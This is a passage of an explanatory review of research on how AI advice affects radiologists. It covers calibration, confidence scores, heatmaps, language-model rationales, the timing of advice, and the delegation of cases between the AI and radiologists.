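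After this correction, the gains still ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 points. Radiologists' unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the advice could noticeably change how a radiologist compared with her colleagues. On the broad question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the gains ranged much more widely, from −8.9 to +5.6 points.

To see how well a perfect predictor could do, the researchers split the radiologists into those with above-median gains and the rest. The two groups had average gains of +0.47 and −0.36, a gap of 0.83. The gap is highly significant, but it is weak evidence of real differences between radiologists, since groups sorted by their results will always differ. It is useful as a benchmark for how well traits that a hospital could know in advance predict who gains.

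Radiologists with more than six years' experience did not gain significantly more or less from AI advice than the others, and neither did chest specialists or people who had used AI tools before. The researchers also combined the three traits in one model, fitted it to half the radiologists and used it to predict the gains of the other half, then swapped the halves. The radiologists predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points on average, and those predicted to gain less gained 0.09. Each average is uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so experience might still have a modest effect.

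Skill didn't reliably predict gains either, as radiologists with larger unaided errors did not gain significantly more from the advice. The better readers generally remained better once everyone had AI. A meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, similarly found that junior doctors using AI scored lower than senior doctors using AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. This compares final scores, so it doesn't show which group gained more.

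The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more than any of these traits. When the prediction was within 20 points of the panel's probability, the advice reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, the advice increased their errors by 16.8 points. Predictions that were too low did less harm than predictions that were too high by the same amount, and often helped. This may be because the radiologists' own probabilities tended to be too high, so a low prediction pulled them in the right direction. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mechanism from these patterns, because the AI's prediction may be correlated with other factors that affect how much the advice helps, such as the panel's probability and the radiologist's own.

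### Why weak readers seem to gain more

Some studies seem to support the common expectation that AI helps the weakest readers most, but the evidence from *The virtual reference radiologist* is weak. The number of correct diagnoses rose most among radiologists with little experience, but overall accuracy rose only from 75.4% to 78.3%. That increase could be due to chance, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from comparing gains within the study.

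In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, two radiologists read lung cancer scans with and without AI. The one with the lower unaided score improved significantly with AI, and the other did not. The study suggests a ceiling effect, where a good reader has little room to improve. The weaker reader had 26 years of experience and the other had 15, so years of experience can be a poor measure of skill.

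Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern even if the AI had no effect. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists typically have an error of 10 points. In the unaided session, one is unlucky and has an error of 12, while the other is lucky and has an error of 8. In the assisted session, both return to about 10. The AI then seems to have reduced the apparently weaker radiologist's error by 2 points and increased the apparently stronger one's by 2.

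This illusion grows with the share of the variance in unaided scores that is due to luck. If that share is 30% and the AI has the same effect on everyone, a radiologist whose unaided error is 1 point higher will, on average, seem to gain 0.3 points more.

Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring skill and gain on different patients. They calculated a radiologist's gain using one patient and her skill using all the others, then repeated this for each patient, so an unlucky reading could no longer make her look both unskilled and much improved. When they deliberately used the same patients for both, each extra point of unaided error appeared to bring 0.31 points of extra gain, a highly significant result. With separate patients, the relationship was no longer significant.

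This objection applies to studies that sort readers by their measured scores. It is weaker when researchers sort them by years of experience, which don't depend on how well someone performed on a given day.

### Knowing how good one is

To use advice well, people need to know how reliable their own judgment is. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* by asking members of the public to judge whether people in photographs were over 21. Participants with less ability gained more from AI. Among those of equal ability, participants with accurate beliefs about their own ability gained more. Those who knew they were bad at the task gained the most.

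Martin, a co-author of that experiment, looked for the same pattern among all 227 radiologists. For each finding, he converted the radiologist's probability into a yes-or-no answer and a confidence level. A radiologist who gives a 30% chance of pneumonia counts as answering no with 70% confidence. He measured ability as the share of a radiologist's unaided answers that matched the panel's, and calibration as how close her average confidence came to that share. Like Yu and colleagues, he measured traits and gains on different patients.

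The table shows the accuracy gain from AI, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait. The average gain was 0.52 points.

| Analysis | Higher unaided accuracy | Better calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.34 (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.01 (p = 0.96) |
| Both together | −0.69 (p = 0.005) | +0.49 (p = 0.026) |
| Both together, 140 radiologists | −0.43 (p = 0.195) | +0.34 (p = 0.246) |

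Accuracy and calibration each predict little about how much a radiologist gains from AI advice, but they predict more when analyzed together. The more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, with the figures implying a correlation of about 0.7. Because accuracy goes with smaller gains and calibration with larger ones, their effects offset each other when the analysis includes only one of them.

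Yu and colleagues did not measure this kind of calibration, which is probably one reason they missed the pattern. They also had fewer radiologists and scored errors in probability instead of right and wrong answers. The last row of the table suggests that the number of radiologists matters, since neither link is significant among 140 of them, though Martin could not confirm that these are exactly the same 140 that Yu and colleagues studied. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. On accuracy alone, Martin's result also falls short of the usual standard of significance.

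The link between calibration and gains is fairly tentative. It always had the same sign, but it was not statistically significant when Martin gave each radiologist equal weight (p = 0.054) or when he used only the first design (p = 0.17) or only the second (p = 0.30). It was strongest in the third design, where every assisted reading was also a second look at the X-ray. Martin did not preregister the analysis.

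It is also unclear what the calibration score measures. Among overconfident radiologists of equal accuracy, the better calibrated are the less confident. They may gain more because they are more willing to change their minds, whether or not they understand their own weaknesses. When Martin used a score that separates overconfidence from underconfidence, more confident radiologists seemed to gain less, but the link was not significant (p = 0.12).

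### Two equally accurate radiologists

An example shows why self-knowledge could matter and why it may not show up in an average. Dr Adams and Dr Brown each read 100 X-rays and get 80 right. Dr Adams knows which of her readings are doubtful. She is 98% sure of 50 readings and gets 49 of them right, and she is 62% sure of the other 50 and gets 31 right. Dr Brown is 80% sure of every reading.

Both radiologists see the same AI answers, which are right for 38 of the 50 X-rays that Dr Adams finds easy and 38 of the 50 that she finds doubtful. Dr Adams keeps her own answers on the easy ones and uses the AI's on the doubtful ones. She gets 49 + 38 = 87 right, more than either she or the AI would alone. The AI is right only 76 times in 100, and Dr Brown can't tell when it is right and she is wrong, so she would do best to ignore it. If she instead accepts its answer in a random half of their disagreements,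 she will get about 78 right, fewer than she would alone.

Dr Adams's advantage depends on the AI making different mistakes from hers. If the AI were right on 45 of her easy X-rays and 31 of her doubtful ones, its total would still be 76. But she would stay at 80 if she took its answers on the doubtful ones, because it would be no better than she is on those.

Martin's measure gives these two radiologists the same score. Both have an average confidence of 80% and are right 80% of the time, so both have perfect calibration. Martin also tried a finer measure, which sorts a radiologist's probabilities into ten groups and compares each group with how often the finding was present. The two would score the same on that as well, because Dr Brown's 80% judgments are also right 80% of the time.

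His measure would identify a third radiologist, Dr Clark, who is also right 80 times in 100 but feels 95% sure every time. If she were offered an AI that is right 90 times in 100, she would see no reason to follow it and would get 10 fewer cases right per 100 than if she did. Average calibration can therefore help a radiologist decide whether to trust an AI in general, but to decide which cases to trust it on, she needs to be more confident when she is right than when she is wrong.

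### What this means for personalised assistance

Pranav Rajpurkar, a senior researcher on the Yu study, concluded in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* that assistive AI needs to be personalised. Since no trait reliably predicts who benefits, Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response on cases like those she will see at work before deciding whether to give her the AI.

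Such a test would need many cases. In Martin's data, the gain had a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points across patients. As a rough guide, if a radiologist read 50 patients with and without AI, her average gain would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, more than twice the average gain in the experiment. Reducing that to 0.5 points would take about 350 patients, each read twice and with a known diagnosis. A smaller test could still identify a radiologist whom the AI affects very strongly.

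Teaching radiologists to judge their own reliability might be more practical than selecting them. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports an experiment on people who weren't radiologists, some of whom got help calibrating their confidence. When those who got help disagreed with the AI, they were more likely than the other participants to go with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Only that group's final accuracy exceeded the AI's 75%. But the group already scored 78% before seeing the AI's answers, so much of its advantage over the AI came from better unaided judgments.

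None of these studies trained radiologists in this way or assigned AI to them based on their calibration. They also don't show whether a radiologist who gains from one AI system would gain from another, or would still gain a year later. Yu and colleagues could not study changes over time because the experiment presented its conditions in random order. Expertise might also matter more when the AI gives persuasive explanations for wrong answers, but the AI in this experiment showed only probabilities. Researchers could already use the experiment's public dataset to check whether radiologists who are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong gain more from the advice.

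## Changing what the AI says and when it says it

Nobody has yet shown how to identify the radiologists who gain from AI advice. Chen and colleagues gave the prostate radiologists feedback, but only as overall scores, and it brought no measurable gain. Most experiments on remedies change the advice instead. They vary the confidence attached to it, the explanation, the marks on the image, whether the result stays in the patient's file, or when the radiologist sees it.

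A remedy can look successful for the wrong reason. If a new display halves the number of times radiologists accept wrong advice, they may have become better at spotting the AI's errors, or they may be following the AI half as often and so also rejecting more of its correct advice. To tell these apart, a study has to report what radiologists did when the AI was right as well as when it was wrong.

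### When a stated confidence helps

An AI that gives its confidence in each answer could help the radiologist decide when to follow it, but a misleading figure can be worse than none. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 scans right. It gives 99% confidence on 60 of them and gets 57 right, then gives 90% confidence on the other 40 and gets only 23 right. A radiologist working alone would get 30 of those 40 right. She should follow the AI on the 60 scans and rely on her own judgment on the 40, for a total of 87. But the AI's stated 90% is higher than her own 75%, so she follows it on every scan and gets 80. With calibrated figures of 95% for the 60 scans and 58% for the 40, she could have seen when to rely on her own judgment.

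Calibration isn't enough either. Like Dr Brown, who was 80% sure of every reading, an AI could be right about its overall accuracy without showing which of its answers to doubt. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of language models on Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training, therefore separately measures how closely confidence matches accuracy and how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

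One of the two faults is easier to repair than the other. Researchers can use a record of past cases to discover that "90%" really means 58% and relabel it, but relabelling can't fix an AI that gives every scan the same number.

### Confident mistakes in RadLE 2.0

RadLE 2.0 (short for "Radiology's Last Exam") is a 2026 test of whether an AI's confidence is lower when its diagnosis is likely to be wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India ran 16 models on 200 cases and compared them with a panel of radiologists. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could also answer "I don't know". High-confidence correct answers earned full points, high-confidence wrong answers lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

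The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct diagnoses of any model, nearly as many as the radiologists, but scored lower than Claude Fable 5, so most of its shortfall must come from high confidence in wrong answers or low confidence in right ones. Several of the leading commercial models made many mistakes with high confidence. Models that anyone can download and models trained specifically for medicine did worse. They answered almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

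If the scoring adds as many points for a right answer as it subtracts for a wrong one at each confidence level, a model that is right 60% of the time does best by always claiming full confidence, because more points are at stake at higher confidence and the model is right more often than wrong. A model that is right less than half the time does best by not answering. The score therefore shows whether a model can recognise cases it will probably get wrong, but not whether it is right 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence.

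RadLE tests general-purpose chatbots on difficult cases, so its results may not apply to the specialised software that most hospitals use. The models are also improving fast. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, November 2025) reported 51% accuracy for that model on the first version of the test, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. Because RadLE tests models and radiologists separately, it can't show how radiologists would respond to the models' confidence ratings.

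### Repairing the numbers

Platt scaling, a common way to correct a model's stated confidence, fits a curve to past cases that relates stated confidence to how often the model was right, then uses that curve to adjust the confidence stated in new cases. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) applied it to models that answer questions about medical images. On a set of radiology questions, Platt scaling reduced one small model's calibration error from 0.257 to 0.150, but reduced the error of a model with 16 times as many parameters only from 0.210 to 0.194. It also doesn't change how a model's answers rank by confidence.

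To improve the ranking, researchers have to change the model. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trained a report-drafting model to state its confidence more accurately, on a scale up to 10. Before the training, outputs with a confidence of at least 6 had a factual precision of 42.6%, and those with a 10 were barely better, at 44.7%. Afterwards, the figures were 47.1% and 64.2%. High confidence had become informative, but only 53 outputs received a 10, down from 1,379. A radiologist who treated a 10 as certainty would still be wrong about a third of the time.

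Software can also use a more reliable confidence score to determine when to give no answer. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) simulated this on multiple-choice questions about medical images, with models withholding any recommendation whose confidence fell below 6. Models using the paper's calibration method gave fewer wrong recommendations than those using the alternatives, because they abstained more often when unsure. The benefit depends on how well the radiologist answers the questions the models leave unanswered.

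AI that drafts reports may express its confidence in words that radiologists themselves use inconsistently. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) examined 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. How well the radiologists' wording matched the facts varied by disease and by radiologist. The paper's method for correcting the wording would replace "present" and "likely" with "may" for oedema (fluid in the lungs). A draft that uses "likely" correctly could still mislead a radiologist who means something else by it.

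### Do radiologists use the number or the flag?

Even a good confidence score may have little influence if something more eye-catching appears beside it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. The AI showed its confidence in each finding and added a red triangle if that confidence was at least 60%.

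Radiologists who relied on the AI's number should have treated 59% and 60% alike, since the evidence for a finding is almost the same at both. But those who saw the advice from the start reported 20% of findings when the AI's confidence was between 55% and 59%, and 48% when it was between 60% and 65%. The jump at the threshold itself, estimated from a fitted curve, was 24 percentage points. The instructions warned participants that the numbers might not be true probabilities, which may have encouraged them to rely on the triangle.

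The choice of threshold therefore affects what advice radiologists get. Taib and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the mammography readers who missed more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked, and recommend considering this effect when setting thresholds. A lower threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked but put more marks on healthy tissue. It would probably do more to change which errors radiologists make than to help them recognise the AI's errors.

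### Heatmaps that reduced over-reliance

An explanation is supposed to let the radiologist check the AI's advice. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an early experiment, led by Susanne Gaube, in which doctors read chest X-rays with annotated AI advice. Internal medicine and emergency doctors became significantly more accurate. Radiologists became more confident, but their accuracy improved only slightly, which could have been due to chance.

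A 2026 study by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, found a much larger effect on over-reliance. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with AI plus heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly moved the AI's rating one category up or down the BI-RADS scale in 30% of cases. The radiologists saw the AI's advice first in half of these altered cases, and only after an initial reading in the other half.

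| Altered cases in which radiologists went along with the wrong rating | AI only | AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Advice shown after an initial reading | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The heatmaps appeared to halve over-reliance, and the radiologists did not seem to achieve this by rejecting all of the AI's advice. On the cases the researchers had not altered, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. This is what one would expect if heatmaps helped radiologists tell right advice from wrong, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the heatmaps from that of the AI itself.

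The order of the sessions weakens the evidence for heatmaps. By the time the heatmaps appeared, the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice, and they may have become more familiar with the cases or more suspicious of the AI. Heatmaps also lowered the odds of following a wrong rating by less in the study's adjusted estimates (44% for advice shown first and 39% for advice shown second) than in the raw counts (about 60%).

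The experiment could also overstate how much heatmaps help against real errors, because the researchers created the errors by changing the rating that the AI displayed. The heatmaps presumably still showed what had led to the original rating, so a radiologist might be warned by a heatmap that didn't fit the advice. When an AI makes a mistake of its own, the heatmap shows what led to the wrong rating, so it may fit the advice.

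### Rationales that made wrong advice persuasive

Language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences, and Song and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects radiologists' judgment. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. According to RT Medical's trade blog post *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, they worked alone in one session and with a language model in another. The researchers randomised which of two models helped them. GPT-5, which received radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, and GPT-4o, which received the images themselves, was right in 27%.

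Good rationales made readers more willing to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Higher rationale quality lowered the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion by 21% and raised the odds of accepting an incorrect one by 71%. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a mass in a patient's chest wall as synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly identified mucormycosis, a fungal infection. Three of five readers had the wrong diagnosis before reading the rationale, and all five chose the right one afterward.

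Whether better rationales help depends on how often the model is right. Suppose readers start by rejecting 30% of correct suggestions and accepting 30% of wrong ones, and a better rationale changes both odds by the amounts above. Readers would then reject about 25% of correct suggestions and accept about 42% of wrong ones. Over 100 cases with the model that is right 76% of the time, they would accept about four more correct suggestions and three more wrong ones. With the model that is right 27% of the time, they would accept about one more correct suggestion and nine more wrong ones.

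However, the quality of a rationale is hard to separate from the plausibility of the diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis that fits most of the findings is easier both to argue for and to believe, so some of the 71% higher odds may come from the diagnosis rather than the rationale.

Readers with more expertise had 46% lower odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion, and those who were more confident in their own answer had 20% lower odds. Yu and colleagues had found that experience did not predict who gained from CheXpert, which showed only probabilities. Expertise may matter more with a written argument because experts can find faults in it. Readers also made better use of the model's advice when its confidence was higher (odds ratio 3.82), though this association was weaker among experts. This is probably because this model's confident answers were more often right, but RadLE 2.0 suggests that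 one can't count on that.

### Why the findings on explanations conflict

A larger experiment, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), seems to contradict Song and colleagues. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each group diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The other three saw GPT-4's answers, either as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

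The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The list of five did not improve scores significantly, although it was the longest explanation and resembles the way doctors normally weigh alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

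But the groups also received different answers. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step and 15 when asked only for a diagnosis. A radiologist who always copied the model would have gained 5 of the 7.2 percentage points from that extra correct answer alone. Real radiologists copy it less often and would gain less this way, but the comparison still mixes the effect of a better explanation with the effect of more accurate answers. The advantage over the plain diagnosis was also no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences in the radiologists' backgrounds (p = 0.081).

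Part of the conflict therefore comes from what the studies measured. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people follow it more will raise overall accuracy, but will look harmful in a study that examines the wrong advice separately. Spitzer and colleagues' 12.2 points and Song and colleagues' 71% could both be true of the same rationale.

Over-reliance on altered mammogram ratings fell when they came with an explanation, but acceptance of wrong chest diagnoses rose when the explanation was better. The source of the error probably matters. A language model that reaches a wrong diagnosis writes a rationale to support it, so a radiologist reading the rationale may not notice the error, whereas nothing ensured that the heatmaps shown with the altered mammogram ratings would support them. A heatmap also leaves the radiologist to interpret the area it marks, while a rationale does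 some of that interpretation for her.

An explanation can help a radiologist tell right advice from wrong only if explanations for right and wrong advice look different to her. A correct answer can also come with a bad reason. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* measures how often a model picks the correct exam answer but rejects one of the alternatives for a false reason. A radiologist who notices the false reason may reject the correct diagnosis too.

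### Outlining the suspicious area

An outline on the image is a simpler aid than either of these. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested outlines together with the choice of whether to keep the AI's results in the patient's file, which hospitals have to make for every AI system.

Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, each X-ray was labeled "Normal" or "Abnormal". The researchers had chosen these labels themselves, 78 correct and 12 wrong, but presented them as the output of a different AI program each session. They told the radiologists in one of these sessions that the AI's results would not be saved, and in the other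 two that they would. In the last session, a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the label was "Abnormal". The analysis leaves out one radiologist who had not fully believed the cover story.

| | Missed cancers when the label was wrongly "Normal" | False alarms when the label was wrongly "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
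| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels did a lot of harm in every version. With the box, radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that the AI had labelled normal (20.7% against 33.0%, p = 0.04) and recognised more of those it had labelled abnormal. On this evidence, the box helped them use correct advice without making them more likely to accept wrong advice. The fall in false alarms, from 86.0% to 80.5%, could be due to chance (p = 0.19), although the paper lists it among its key points.

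The reduction in missed cancers is odd, because X-rays that the AI wrongly called "normal" had no box and so were displayed in exactly the same way in both conditions. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on the other X-rays and left radiologists with more attention for the unmarked ones. But practice might explain the improvement just as well, because the box session always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time.

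The sample is also tiny. Only four cancers had a wrong "Normal" label, so the five radiologists made just 20 readings of them per condition, and the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% amounts to two or three readings. Larger studies offer some support for marks. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues found that people rejected correct advice on brain scans less often when it came with marks.

### Keeping or deleting the AI's result

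Radiologists raised slightly fewer false alarms when they believed the AI's result would be deleted (80.5% against 86.0%, p = 0.03). They also missed fewer of the cancers that the AI had wrongly cleared, but not significantly fewer (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when there is a record of the disagreement, because agreeing seems safer if the case comes to court.

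The difference in false alarms is about two readings out of 40. The radiologists knew they were taking part in research, so a saved result could not hurt them. The researchers point out that fear of a lawsuit might make the effect larger in practice. That fear might also push radiologists to accept more of the AI's correct alarms, which would make deleting results less attractive.

A hospital that deletes the AI's results loses the record of past cases that it needs to recalibrate the confidence scores or discover that the software is getting worse, a drawback the experiment could not measure. Whether to keep the results is still an open question in practice. *AI for Radiology* (Tejani, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), a guide for radiologists on working with AI results, lists the storage of those results and its legal consequences among the emerging issues.

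### Advice before or after the first reading

Many researchers recommend that radiologists form their own opinion before they see the AI's. They worry that a radiologist who sees the advice first will anchor on it, starting from the AI's answer and not moving far enough away. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in their experiment with the dog X-rays. Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's advice from the start, and the other eight recorded a provisional answer for every finding before they saw it. The standard for a correct diagnosis was the majority opinion of 10 to 13 radiologists who had read the images earlier.

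Radiologists who answered first followed the AI less. They reported 65% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 71% in the other group. The difference came almost entirely from findings that did not need urgent care. For critical findings, the figures were 65% and 67%, perhaps because radiologists checked these carefully whatever the AI showed.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice made radiologists more independent of it but no better at telling good advice from bad. Fogliato and colleagues measured accuracy on the findings where they expected radiologists to disagree least, since the diagnostic standard is most reliable there. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time, against 62% for those who saw the advice from the start. When the AI was right, those who answered first did worse, at 94% against 96%.

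Since the AI was right about 94% of the time, the small loss in accuracy when its advice was correct outweighs the larger gain when it was wrong. Over 1,000 findings, answering first would lose about 19 correct answers and gain about two. The experiment was too small to establish differences of this size, but it provides no evidence that answering first improves accuracy overall. Across all findings, the radiologists who answered first were right 90% of the time, compared with 91% for the others and 94% for the AI alone.

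Once the radiologists had given their answers, they revised only 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Even if every revision had been an improvement, accuracy would have risen by only 0.7 percentage points. The advice barely helped them, and they rated it as less useful than the other group did. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first did not take noticeably longer, and both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image.

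The mammography experiment with the altered ratings also compared the two orders and found hardly any difference. The count was 65 out of 180 when radiologists saw the wrong rating first and 61 out of 180 when they saw it second. The first count includes some radiologists who would have chosen the wrong rating anyway, while the second includes only those who began with the right rating and abandoned it, so if anything the result for advice shown second looks worse. AuntMinnieEurope nevertheless lists an initial unaided reading among the features of a safer workflow, which these figures do little to support.

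The mammography readers revised their readings much more readily than the veterinary radiologists did, and more readily than the prostate radiologists, who seldom followed wrong advice. The size of the change may explain this. Moving a mammogram one BI-RADS category is a smaller concession than changing "cancer" to "no cancer", which means admitting a mistake. The altered ratings were also designed to be plausible. Reading the image first may therefore protect radiologists from advice that flatly contradicts them, but not from wrong advice that differs only slightly from their own reading.

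The prostate experiments had similar results to the dog X-rays. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer from the start sided with it more often but were not significantly more accurate. So changing when the answer appears can control how much radiologists follow the AI. It makes sense to show the answer first if they reject too much good advice, or after they have made their own reading if they accept too much bad advice, so a hospital would have to know which problem it has.

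Legal risk may influence when radiologists look at the AI's advice before research has established which timing is best. In a 2026 experiment with mock jurors, about 75% faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, and 53% faulted one who had read it twice. The experiment didn't test whether a second reading makes the diagnosis more accurate. But radiologists now have a reason to read a scan both before and after they see the AI's advice, even if they then ignore more of the advice that would have helped.

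## Dividing the cases, or combining the two opinions by rule

Confidence scores, heatmaps and changes in timing all leave the radiologist to decide how far to trust the AI on each case. A hospital could relieve her of some of that work through delegation, using a rule to assign each case to the AI alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist assisted by the AI. Alternatively, it could collect the AI's and the radiologist's opinions separately and combine them with a formula.

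### Who should read which case?

Agarwal and colleagues treat delegation as a problem of cost. The software reads every X-ray first, because running it costs almost nothing. For each possible AI prediction, the hospital then chooses the option with the lowest total cost:

> total cost = m × expected diagnostic loss + cost of the radiologist's time

Diagnostic loss counts a missed finding as 1 and a false alarm as one half, which matches the participants' recommendations. The dollar cost of one missed finding is m. A radiologist's time costs $10 per X-ray, about what the researchers paid, whether or not she sees the AI's advice.

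The invented figures below show how the choice works when a missed finding costs $1,000.

| AI's prediction | | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Assisted reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Expected loss | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| | Total cost | **$10** | $26 | $23 |
| 40% | Expected loss | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| | Total cost | $250 | **$190** | $220 |

The hospital should leave the first X-ray to the AI and give the second to a radiologist without showing her the AI's prediction. If a missed finding cost only $100, the AI would be the cheapest option for both X-rays. The radiologist's greater accuracy on the second X-ray is worth her $10 only when a missed finding costs more than about $143.

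Agarwal and colleagues replaced the invented figures with real ones from their experiment with 227 radiologists. For each level of the AI's prediction, they estimated how well the AI, the unaided radiologists and the assisted radiologists had matched the expert panel. These estimates come directly from the readings, not from the updating model, so the doubts about that model's weights don't affect them.

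For airspace opacity, the AI should handle almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should take over more cases, but never more than 51%, and they should read most of those without AI advice.

The division of cases would be very different if radiologists combined the AI's predictions correctly with their own readings. The share of cases read by radiologists with AI assistance would then grow rapidly once a missed finding cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, though, the AI would read 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist who weighed the evidence correctly would reach the same decision as the AI in those cases, and her time would be wasted.

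With real radiologists, assisted reading usually does worse than giving the case to either the AI or the radiologist alone, depending on how confident the AI is. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, it does better alone than a radiologist does with its advice. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better without its advice.

Dividing the cases could bring large gains. Unaided radiologists made errors equivalent to about 12.4 missed findings per 100 cases. Dividing the cases to minimize errors would lower that figure and save $4.90 per case in radiologists' time.

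### From a calculation to a hospital

Agarwal and colleagues computed this policy from readings that radiologists had already made, and nobody has tried it in a clinic. The policy also has the experiment's weaknesses, including a diagnostic standard that consists of five experts' opinions.

It also covers only one finding at a time. The AI might be sure that a patient has no airspace opacity but unsure about the heart. A radiologist would still have to open the X-ray, so the hospital would save little. If the AI could settle each finding in 49% of patients, independently of the others, it could settle two findings in only 24% of patients and five in about 3%. Findings tend to occur together, so the real figures would be higher, but a rule for whole X-rays would still save less time than a rule for one finding. Agarwal and colleagues consider their approach best suited to cases where the treating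 doctor has one particular finding in mind.

Radiologists might also behave differently once they knew about the rule. In the experiment, they had no reason to think that an X-ray without AI advice was unusual. Under delegation, they could infer something about a case from the fact that it was sent to them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the AI clears 500 patients, 5 of whom have it. Of the 500 who go to a radiologist, 95 have the disease, so the base rate rises from 10% to 19%. A radiologist who doesn't know this will underestimate the chance of disease, and one who does may overreact. Agarwal and colleagues leave such responses to future work.

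The law is another obstacle, because the AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for clinical decisions usually support a doctor rather than operate on their own.

### Separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, has since argued publicly for dividing the work. He and Eric Topol of Scripps Research made the case in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, they think that radiologists are caught between distrusting AI and depending on it. Unclear workflows and worries about liability make things worse. They propose three models:

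- In the AI-first model, the AI does the first part of the work, such as gathering the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- In the doctor-first model, the radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI then writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- In the case allocation model, some cases go to the AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both, depending on how complex and how clear they are.

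Only the third is delegation in Agarwal and colleagues' sense. The first two avoid the problem differently, because the AI no longer gives a second opinion on the same image. A summary of the patient's records mostly gives the radiologist information she could not have seen on the scan, so she is unlikely to count the same evidence twice. An incomplete summary could still mislead her.

Rajpurkar and Topol expect hospitals to mix the models. A trauma centre might use the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when teaching trainees. But the editorial is a proposal, and they call for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. They also say the general-purpose systems they have in mind, which could handle routine tasks and draft reports as well as a senior trainee, do not exist yet.

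### Why keep assisted reading?

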